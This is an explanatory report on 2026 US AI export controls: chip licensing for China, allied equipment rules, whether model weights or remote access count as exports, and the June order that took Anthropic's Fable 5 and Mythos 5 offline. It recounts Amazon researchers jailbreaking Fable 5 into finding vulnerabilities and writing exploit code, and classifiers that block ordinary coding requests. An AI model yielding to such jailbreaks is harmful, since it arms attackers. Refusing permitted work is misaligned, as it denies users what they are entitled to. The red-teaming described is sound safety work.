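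BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The easier policy covers only exports from the United States, and a laboratory there must test samples from every shipment before export, so chips made elsewhere have to pass through the country to qualify. The table compares the new limits with the specifications of four chips.

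| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is within 1 per cent of the TPP limit, so BIS apparently set the limit to include it. The B200 is part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the Trump administration never approved for sale to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

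An applicant must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. A chip's shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States, measured by total TPP. BIS counts American sales since the chip's launch, so the allowance grows as Americans buy more. If American customers had bought two million H200s, for example, Nvidia could ship up to one million to China and Macau. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the chips may not go to military users.

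Two reports raise doubts about how strictly officials applied these conditions. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three unnamed sources in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* describes a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. According to the summary, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions, Nvidia passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance for comment, and the lawyer then explained the Chinese companies' views to US officials. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but some of the conditions were meant to constrain these same Chinese buyers. It is unclear whether the department changed anything in response to their comments.

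### What reached China

The US government approved far more AI chips for sale to China than China received. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports licensing data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee for December 2025 to May 2026, including approvals for Nvidia and AMD chips. Some of the approvals were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of companies it alleges have military ties.

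In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By late August, Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China but still forecast no data-centre revenue from the country (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*).

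Sales then rose sharply. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4bn of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That was about 2 per cent of its reported data-centre revenue of $107.6bn for the quarter. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China, but gave no reason.

Financial Express cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. These figures are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4bn covered all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the normal price. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the sales yet, or the Hong Kong figure may be wrong. Either way, the Chinese government did at least as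 much as BIS to limit how many H200s its companies received in 2026.

### Chip licensing for China in December 2026

BIS's January 2026 licensing policy for chips covered by 3A090.a or 3A090.b appears to remain in force. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not include the policy in its list of the main changes BIS made in November. A Business Standard explainer that covers the November rule still describes H200 licences as issued case by case.

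| Transaction | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|
| Export from the United States to a user in China or Macau, with the chip within the January limits and all certifications in place | Case by case |
| Resale of the same chip to China from a third country, or transfer within China | Presumption of denial |
| Any sale to China of a chip above the January limits | Presumption of denial |
| Direct sale to a Chinese company's operation outside China | Presumption of denial |

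Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) highlights the strict treatment of resales, which means that a Chinese company cannot simply pass licensed H200s to another. The policy also, oddly, encourages Chinese companies to keep their chips in China. Alibaba has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Beijing than for the same chips at its own data centre in Singapore, although American officials could inspect the Singapore site much more easily.

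A favourable licensing policy doesn't oblige BIS to approve licences or Nvidia to sell. The H200 can still be legally exported to China under licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it there.

### Why allied governments use their own lists

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and Japanese companies make much of the equipment for coating, etching and cleaning silicon. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can claim jurisdiction over some of these products, but foreign governments resent this, and American officials generally prefer those governments to impose their own controls.

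During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members. Members agreed on lists of goods to keep from communist countries, and any member could block another's request for an exception. COCOM had no treaty and no enforcement powers, so each member had to apply the lists through its own laws.

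The system depended on governments that sometimes put exports ahead of shared security rules. In the 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway illegally supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Congress responded in 1988 by barring both companies' products from the United States for three years, but the Soviet Union had received the machines years earlier.

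COCOM closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started in 1996 and has 42 members. They agree on lists of sensitive goods and tell each other about some of the licences they refuse, but no member can veto another's exports. Every change to the lists requires consensus, and Russia, which is a member, has blocked many proposed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. China, Taiwan and Israel are not members.

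Governments that want new chip controls have therefore written them into national law and coordinated informally. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 by not licensing their export. In September 2023 it also began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, the previous generation. The US government went further with its October 2023 equipment rule, which covered some older ASML machines if they contained any American content and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. A year later, the Netherlands took over the licensing of these machines, and in April 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment to its controls.

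Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. It made licensing simpler for 42 friendly destinations, excluding China, though neither the Japanese nor the Dutch rules name China as their target. When the United States claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made machines in December 2024, it rewarded this cooperation by exempting equipment from Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries, but not from South Korea or Taiwan.

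The European Union has a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses, but national authorities decide on licences because member states remain responsible for national security. A member state can also add its own items, as the Netherlands did. In 2025 the EU added some chipmaking equipment and other technologies to the common list after Russia blocked controls on them under the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United Kingdom keeps a separate list and added controls on semiconductor technology in 2024.

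Taiwan follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member and requires permits to export strategic goods. In June 2025 it put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers. South Korea is a member of Wassenaar but has been more reluctant to restrict sales to China, where Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories. Much of the restriction on South Korean sales comes from American law, because the December 2024 memory rule applies to Korean products made with US technology.

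Allied controls matter most for the few chipmaking machines that only Dutch or Japanese companies make. They matter less for sales of finished AI chips, because American companies design most of these chips and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can control them directly.

### Bills before the US Congress

Many members of Congress think the administration has been too lenient, and several bills would reduce its discretion. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), only one of them had passed the House as of mid-November, a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would let BIS control remote access to chips. Senators were considering proposals on chip tracking, congressional review of licences and allied equipment controls, none of which had become law.

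The Chip Security Act is the main proposal for tracking exported chips. It would require advanced chips to have a location-verification mechanism before they are exported, and exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved to an unauthorized location. BIS could then check where a chip was after its sale, but not how it was being used.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, proposed in the House, would treat advanced chips somewhat like weapons. Two committees would have 30 days to review a proposed sale to China or another adversary, and Congress could block it. If the act had been in force in early 2026, lawmakers would have learned about the H200 approvals before the sales, instead of getting the data months later.

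Under the proposal on allies, the United States would press countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to match its restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Congress cannot change Dutch law, but it can tell BIS to restrict sales of foreign machines that contain American parts or technology. That might stop more equipment from reaching China, but it could also encourage ASML and its competitors to redesign their machines without American components.

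The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of the bills that have not become law by then will lapse, although members can reintroduce them.

### Whether a licence depends on how the buyer releases models

The main chip rules depend on a chip's performance and destination, the buyer's ownership and whether the use is military, so a reckless release does not make a licence harder to get. A Chinese lab that tests its models for months faces the same presumption of denial and the same limits on total processing performance (TPP) as one that publishes dangerous weights overnight. The equipment rules are even less connected to release decisions, since they concern factories that may never deal with an AI developer.

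The closest thing to an exception is a condition in the January 2026 rule. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer and its cloud customers will not transfer weights trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS authorises it. The buyer and its customers also must not give military users, or others barred from receiving the chips, remote access to "any algorithm trained on" them.

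Read literally, this rule would prohibit many open-weight releases. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, publishes the weights of its Qwen models and was among the companies approved to buy H200s. If it trained a Qwen model on those chips and let anyone download it, it would be transferring the weights to undisclosed users. Even a public chatbot could be a problem, because a Chinese army officer might use it. BIS probably did not intend to ban public chatbots, and the rule does not mention open-weight models or safety testing. The stated concern is that barred users might get through a cloud company what they could not buy directly.

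The condition would also control releases unevenly. It covers a lab that rents H200s from Alibaba but not one that buys them only for its own use. The exporter makes the certification, so Nvidia would have to find out what its customers' customers had done with their models. BIS would need evidence of which chips had trained a particular model, and a developer could easily conceal this. Still, the January rule attaches a condition about model weights to a hardware licence, and BIS did not need a new law from Congress to write it.

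## When giving someone access to a model counts as an export

BIS can require a licence when someone exports an item, sends it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country. These categories suit chips well but AI models less well, because a foreigner can benefit from a model without receiving it. A developer might send someone a copy of the weights, but it might instead teach them how it trained the model, or let them use the model over the internet while the weights stay on a server in Virginia.

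Apart from deemed exports, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind BIS's regulations, defines an export as shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States. A developer that copies model weights to a foreign server is clearly transmitting something. Lawyers disagree about whether a developer is also exporting when it lets a foreign user query the model and sends back only the answers.

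### The 2025 control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created ECCN 4E091, the first control-list entry for model weights. BIS chose the weights because it thought they were essential to a hostile government. Model architectures are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, but producing the weights of a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Someone who has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily than someone who only uses it through a chatbot.

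The entry covered a model's weights, the values it learns in training, if the training took 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. BIS used the number of operations as a proxy for ability because models trained with more computation generally perform better. It said it would consider better measures if any appeared. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting the training data did not. BIS would normally refuse licences to send weights outside the United States and 18 listed partners. Companies headquartered in any of these places could store weights in most other countries without a licence if they met security conditions.

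The rule also covered foreign models. If a French lab trained a closed model of this size on Nvidia chips that were subject to the EAR, the weights would be subject to the EAR too. The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also covered foreign weights that someone later fine-tuned or compressed. It warned American cloud companies that they might be aiding an illegal export if they helped a customer from outside the listed countries train such a model and the customer then took the weights home.

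BIS exempted open-weight models of any size. It knew of none trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations, and it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. For example, small research groups used them to study AI safety, and small companies built translation tools on them.

Closed models weaker than the best open model were also exempt, because nobody would have reason to steal one when a better model was free. To apply this exemption, a developer had to estimate how many operations it would take to train a model as capable as the best open one, with capability judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations than this estimate needed no licence. The exemption would therefore have covered more closed models as open models improved, and a Chinese developer could have exempted American closed models by publishing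 a better open one.

Models with similar combined benchmark scores can differ greatly in one dangerous skill. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the British and American test of Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's open-weight model, on 41 recent vulnerabilities in a browser component. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, while the most capable closed models averaged about 20 successes. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which is fair here because someone who stole the weights could do the same. If K3 had matched the closed models on general benchmarks, the 2025 rule could have exempted the closed models even though they were much better at attacking computers.

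Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, calls this kind of test an incremental-risk approach because it depends on what a model adds to the abilities an adversary can already get elsewhere. The alternative, controlling any model that has a sensitive capability, is easier to administer but could cover nearly every frontier model. The best argument for this alternative, which Hoefer also gives, is that nobody can take back a capability after it has spread, so officials who wait for proof that it is new may act too late.

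Developers never had to comply with ECCN 4E091. The rule gave them until 15 May 2025 to comply, but shortly before that date Jeffrey Kessler told BIS's enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. Since then, developers have usually been able to send weights abroad without a licence.

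### Knowing how to train a model

The 2025 entry did not cover training methods, although they can be very valuable. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that private advances in algorithms let developers of closed models get more capability from the same computation. An engineer who explained such a method to a rival lab might save it months of work without sharing any model weights.

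US export law can cover knowledge of AI training methods, because the statute's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, whether written or spoken. But the control list has no general entry for these methods, so American labs can usually share them with foreign colleagues without a licence. The regulations don't cover research that a lab has already published.

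BIS could send a lab a letter requiring a licence to export particular methods. The requirement would be difficult to enforce because a conversation between two engineers, unlike a large file transfer, leaves no record on a server. For now, labs rely mostly on employment contracts and trade-secret law, which protect their commercial interests but may not match the government's security concerns.

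### Using a model over the internet

Until June 2026, BIS generally advised that using software over a network was not an export. In a 2009 opinion quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it concluded that a company renting out computing power was not sending the customer any "commodity, software, or technology". An opinion in 2011 dealt with a cloud provider's foreign staff, and one in 2014 with customers who used software online without downloading it. Businesses relied on all three, and Mayer Brown found them still on BIS's website after the June order.

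The AI Diffusion Rule took the same approach. BIS said the rule placed no new restrictions on applications or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other programs send requests to a model. The agency presented this as an advantage of controlling weights, since people around the world could keep using the best American models while the weights stayed in secure places.

A model's answer might be an export even if access to the model is not. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the definition of technology arguably covers some outputs, such as information necessary to develop controlled hacking software. If a model sent a foreign user instructions for building a controlled item, it would be odd for the law to treat them differently from the same instructions written by an engineer. But this argument supports controlling particular answers. To ban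 all foreign use on this basis, Rozenshtein says, the government would have to show that the developer's safeguards could not reliably block dangerous answers.

The June 2026 order went much further than the earlier opinions. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown reports that the order cited two legal grounds.

Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act tells the Commerce Department to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, such as informing a person that they need a licence. However, these controls apply to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. BIS asked for comments on AI as a broad category in 2018. The government would have a stronger case under section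 4817 if it had then identified the kind of model it wanted to control, instead of relying on a request that covered the whole field.

The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk of its diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for this concern. But the firm says using the provision to require a licence for every foreigner in the world is unprecedented. BIS's private letters usually concern particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

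Both provisions let the government restrict exports, but neither defines using a model over a network as an export. The order also depended on the models themselves being controlled technology. Mayer Brown says the letter did not identify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but it has since at least 1996, long before anyone used the word for systems like Claude.

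The government can argue that a foreign spy who can use a model whenever he likes gets much of the benefit of owning it. It can also argue that advisory opinions about ordinary business software were never meant for a system that writes attack code, and that agencies may change their interpretations. These are good reasons for Congress to give BIS the power to control remote access, but they are less persuasive as arguments that BIS already has it. The current statute refers to transmitting an item, and the weights stay where they are when a customer sends a request. A 2024 Supreme Court decision also requires federal judges to interpret ambiguous statutes without deferring to the agency's view.

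### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would remove much of the uncertainty. According to Baker McKenzie, it would let BIS extend export controls to remote access to American goods, software or technology if their use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Most of the public debate has been about Chinese companies renting AI chips, but the bill's reference to software and technology could also cover hosted models.

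The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and it went to the Senate banking committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate had not passed it by late November. Lawmakers were also trying to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one proposal would ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips. That ban would not settle whether using a model counts as an export.

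Opponents of the June order treat the bill as evidence that BIS does not already have the power. The argument has some force, especially since WilmerHale says BIS itself had pressed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. But courts give limited weight to bills that Congress has not enacted, and members may vote for one just to clarify an existing power.

BIS restricted remote use of chips in November 2026 without waiting for the bill. Part of that rule has a somewhat firmer legal basis than the order on models, because it concerns hardware already exported. If a data centre in Malaysia starts using its chips for a restricted customer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia. BIS could not apply this reasoning to a model running on chips in Virginia, since neither the chips nor the weights have left the United States.

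Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical criteria for dangerous models under ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list. In 2020 BIS used this category for certain software that trained neural networks to analyse satellite images. With public criteria, every developer would know which models were covered, but the criteria would not make remote use an export.

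### Published information and the encryption cases

The exemption for published information depends on whether people can freely obtain something and pass it on. Letting anyone subscribe to a paid chatbot does not publish the model, because subscribers never receive it. Open-weight models usually count as published, but some have licences that restrict who may use or redistribute them. If a developer lets people download its weights but forbids them to share copies, the weights may not legally count as published.

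The US government once refused to apply this exemption to encryption software. Until 1996 the State Department controlled most strong encryption as a weapon. President Clinton then moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, but the new rules still required a licence to post its source code online, even though an author could freely export the same code in a printed book.

Several programmers and academics challenged the export controls on encryption as violations of free speech. Philip Karn, an engineer, had permission to export a book on cryptography but not a disk containing the code printed in it. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington upheld the restriction, reasoning that the government was regulating the code for what it could do on a computer, regardless of the ideas it expressed. An appeals court sent the case back after responsibility for encryption moved to the Commerce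 Department.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had more success. In May 1999 two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel in California held that encryption source code was protected speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. They found the licensing system unconstitutional because it gave officials too much discretion over what people could publish and did not guarantee a prompt decision or adequate review by a court. They limited the ruling to source code. Later that year the court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing.

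Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his students. In April 2000 another appeals court agreed with him that source code was protected speech, but said the government could regulate code more easily than ordinary writing because code also makes computers do things. It returned the case to a lower court to be considered under the new rules, without deciding whether those rules were constitutional.

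Hoefer says the policy debates that followed the encryption suits established that the government can control intangible code. The government has done so, but the suits left open the narrower question of whether it can require a licence before someone publishes that code. The strongest ruling against such a requirement has no force as precedent because the court withdrew it.

Open-weight developers could use parts of these decisions. Their argument is weakest where it compares weights to source code, because people read source code but learn little from reading billions of model parameters. A developer could reply that researchers publish weights so that others can study and test them, a benefit BIS recognised in 2025. The judges' objection to official discretion may help developers more. A private letter that forbids a lab to publish its weights, without a public standard or a deadline for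 a decision, is much like the system the judges rejected in Bernstein's case.

The government relaxed the encryption rules without a final defeat in court. From January 2000, companies could sell most encryption products abroad after a one-time review, and people could publish source code if they sent the government a copy or its web address. In 2021 BIS dropped the notice requirement for code using standard encryption methods. By then encryption was part of everyday banking and shopping, and foreign programmers could supply it as easily as Americans could. A control on weights would come under similar pressure if foreign open models became as good as closed American ones.

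### Five ways of sharing a model

A Brazilian engineer at a Californian lab may need access to the weights to do her job. Giving her controlled technology would be a deemed export to Brazil, unless she were a permanent US resident. The 2025 entry exempted employees of American companies from its licence requirement, and no entry covers weights now, so her employer would not normally need a licence. The June 2026 order, however, covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but a second letter two weeks later exempted them for Mythos 5.

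It is unclear whether model weights fall under the deemed-export rule. The rule covers technology, which is how BIS classified weights in 2025, but it does not cover object code. Weights resemble object code because a computer can use them but a person can hardly read them. With the 2025 entry gone, a court would have less guidance on whether to treat weights as technology or as object code.

If a customer in Toronto pays to use the same model, BIS's older opinions suggest that this is not an export and the developer does not need a licence. The June order treated such access as an export, even though American companies can send most controlled goods to Canada without a licence. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has asked a court to overturn the order. Even if access is not an export, a model's answer could be one if it contained controlled technical information that was not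 already public.

If the developer copies the weights to a server in Dubai to serve customers nearby, it has sent them out of the United States. This is an export on almost any reading, provided the weights are an item under the statute. The 2025 rule would have let an American company do this without a licence if the site was secure enough, but would normally have prevented it from giving the weights to an Emirati company. Today neither transfer automatically needs a licence, although the chips in the server might. Encrypting the copy would only delay the export, because the server has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model.

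Weights fall outside the EAR once their developer puts them on a public website. BIS could try to stop the upload with a letter if it had a legal basis for controlling the weights. A court would then have to decide how much of the reasoning in the encryption cases applied to weights.

Fine-tuned models are harder to classify because two companies may have contributed to the weights. The 2025 rule let developers modify a published model without making it subject to export controls if the extra training stayed below a limit. The limit was the higher of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and a quarter of the operations needed to match the best open model. If matching that model took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, for example, a developer could use up to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the extra training.

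That formula disappeared with the rest of the entry. If a Malaysian company fine-tunes a published American model on its own computers, the original weights are exempt, and the current rules don't clearly bring the new version under US control. If an American company does the same work at home, its version is subject to the EAR until the company publishes it, because the weights are in the United States. The hardest case is a foreign company that receives closed American weights and then changes them. The *de minimis* test would depend on how much of the new model's value comes from controlled American content, but there is no agreed way to divide a model's value between those who first trained it and those who trained it later.

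## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic shut both down worldwide. Over the next 18 days it tightened Fable 5's safeguards and promised the government early access to future models, and the department then withdrew its order. According to Rozenshtein, the government had never before enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

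### The voluntary review system

Earlier that month, President Trump had chosen a much gentler approach, signing a scaled-back executive order on AI security on 2 June. He had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser, David Sacks, raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR.

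Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sending it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

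Trump added that nothing in the section on model review authorised a mandatory licence for releasing an AI model. This limited only what agencies could do under that section, so it did not rule out what the Commerce Department did ten days later. Another section preserved agencies' existing powers, including BIS's power to send "is informed" letters. The executive order also created no rights enforceable in court, so Anthropic could not have sued the government for breaking it.

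The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers might decline to take part in a voluntary review, that the threshold might cover too few models and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Collecting details of unreleased models on government computers would also give hackers an attractive target.

### From release to shutdown

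On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to selected companies in April.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. The public version therefore depended heavily on its safeguards, mainly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many probably harmless requests too, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still get nothing useful.

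The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic gave officials a preview of the model after the executive order and before the release, so the preview lasted a week at most. The government learned of the fault that led to the shutdown through Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

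Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had several calls with senior officials, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its main demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that "until further notice" Anthropic obtain a licence before sending either model to any destination or providing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, HSF Kramer reports, and backed the deadline with a threat of criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

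The letter left Americans free to use the models, but it covered foreigners living in the United States, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking connections from abroad. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and within hours it suspended both models for everyone. It later changed its privacy policy to say it might collect data on users' citizenship.

### Disputed reasons for the order

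Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times, so the government's reasons come mostly from what officials said afterwards. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown the government a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and reluctantly issued the order as a last resort after Amodei refused. A senior official made a similar complaint, saying the company's response to the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

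But Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had contacted the White House.

If Sacks is right, the government penalized a developer for refusing to fix a known fault, which is close to penalizing a reckless release. Kessler's explanation would justify denying foreigners access to the models no matter how responsibly Anthropic had behaved.

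Anthropic disputed how serious the fault was. It said that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that all eight models it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic believed Amazon had reached only probably harmless requests that the classifiers blocked as a precaution.

Anthropic chose the tests and published the results while it was trying to win back customers, so it had a strong interest in this conclusion. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it weakens the government's case considerably, because Kessler had said that the department assesses models at CAISI. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's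 opinion, and Amazon declined to share details of its discussions with the government.

The evidence from outside researchers is thin and mixed. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) relays a report that the head of red-teaming at Britain's AI Safety Institute had announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 a few days before the order. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, so one would have been much more worrying than Amazon's finding. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found one. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that an Anthropic customer that sued the government cited an independent reviewer who considered the order disproportionate.

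Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He could not establish which group it was, how it got access or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their discussions of the jailbreak and the export controls.

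Later accounts differ. Fortune wrote that the group was suspected of having used Amazon's jailbreak, a detail Albergotti had not reported. Two weeks later, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described a concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. If the problem was a partner, better classifiers on Fable 5 would not have helped. The government would have needed control over who received Mythos, and it took that control in its next letter.

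### How the government lifted the restrictions

Anthropic chose to negotiate. Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick and other officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role that helped reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026). The company had a lot at stake. It had filed confidentially to go public only weeks earlier, and its latest valuation was above $900bn.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first because the government could name everyone who would have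 it.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes his letter, in which he said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models".

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
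|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| 26 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | More than 100 approved US institutions, once Anthropic had restored their accounts |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US institutions, with Anthropic and the government discussing access for other partners |

### What changed in the release

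The clearest change was a new classifier trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The figure covers only that technique, so it does not show how well Fable 5 would resist a new one.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and a weaker model answers the requests it blocks. Anthropic said it would try to reduce these false alarms but did not say how common they were.

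Anthropic also promised to give designated officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. The officials could test each model and its safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff. The company offered computing power for government testing and said it would notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for independent testing.

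Some of this was already under way before June. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that let the government test major models before and after release, and Anthropic says the commitments combine existing work with new proposals. The classifier is easier to attribute to the events of June, because Anthropic built it in response to the report that had alarmed the government.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal has four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds to what existing tools offer, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy the technique is to find. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. Outsiders would need to see the report to score it confidently on the others. If the two sides had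 agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have judged the jailbreak by the same criteria.

### OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6

While the restrictions on Anthropic were in force, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. HSF Kramer cites reports that officials wanted OpenAI to begin with a smaller group of approved organisations while the government looked into security concerns. OpenAI released the model to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June, the same day Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return.

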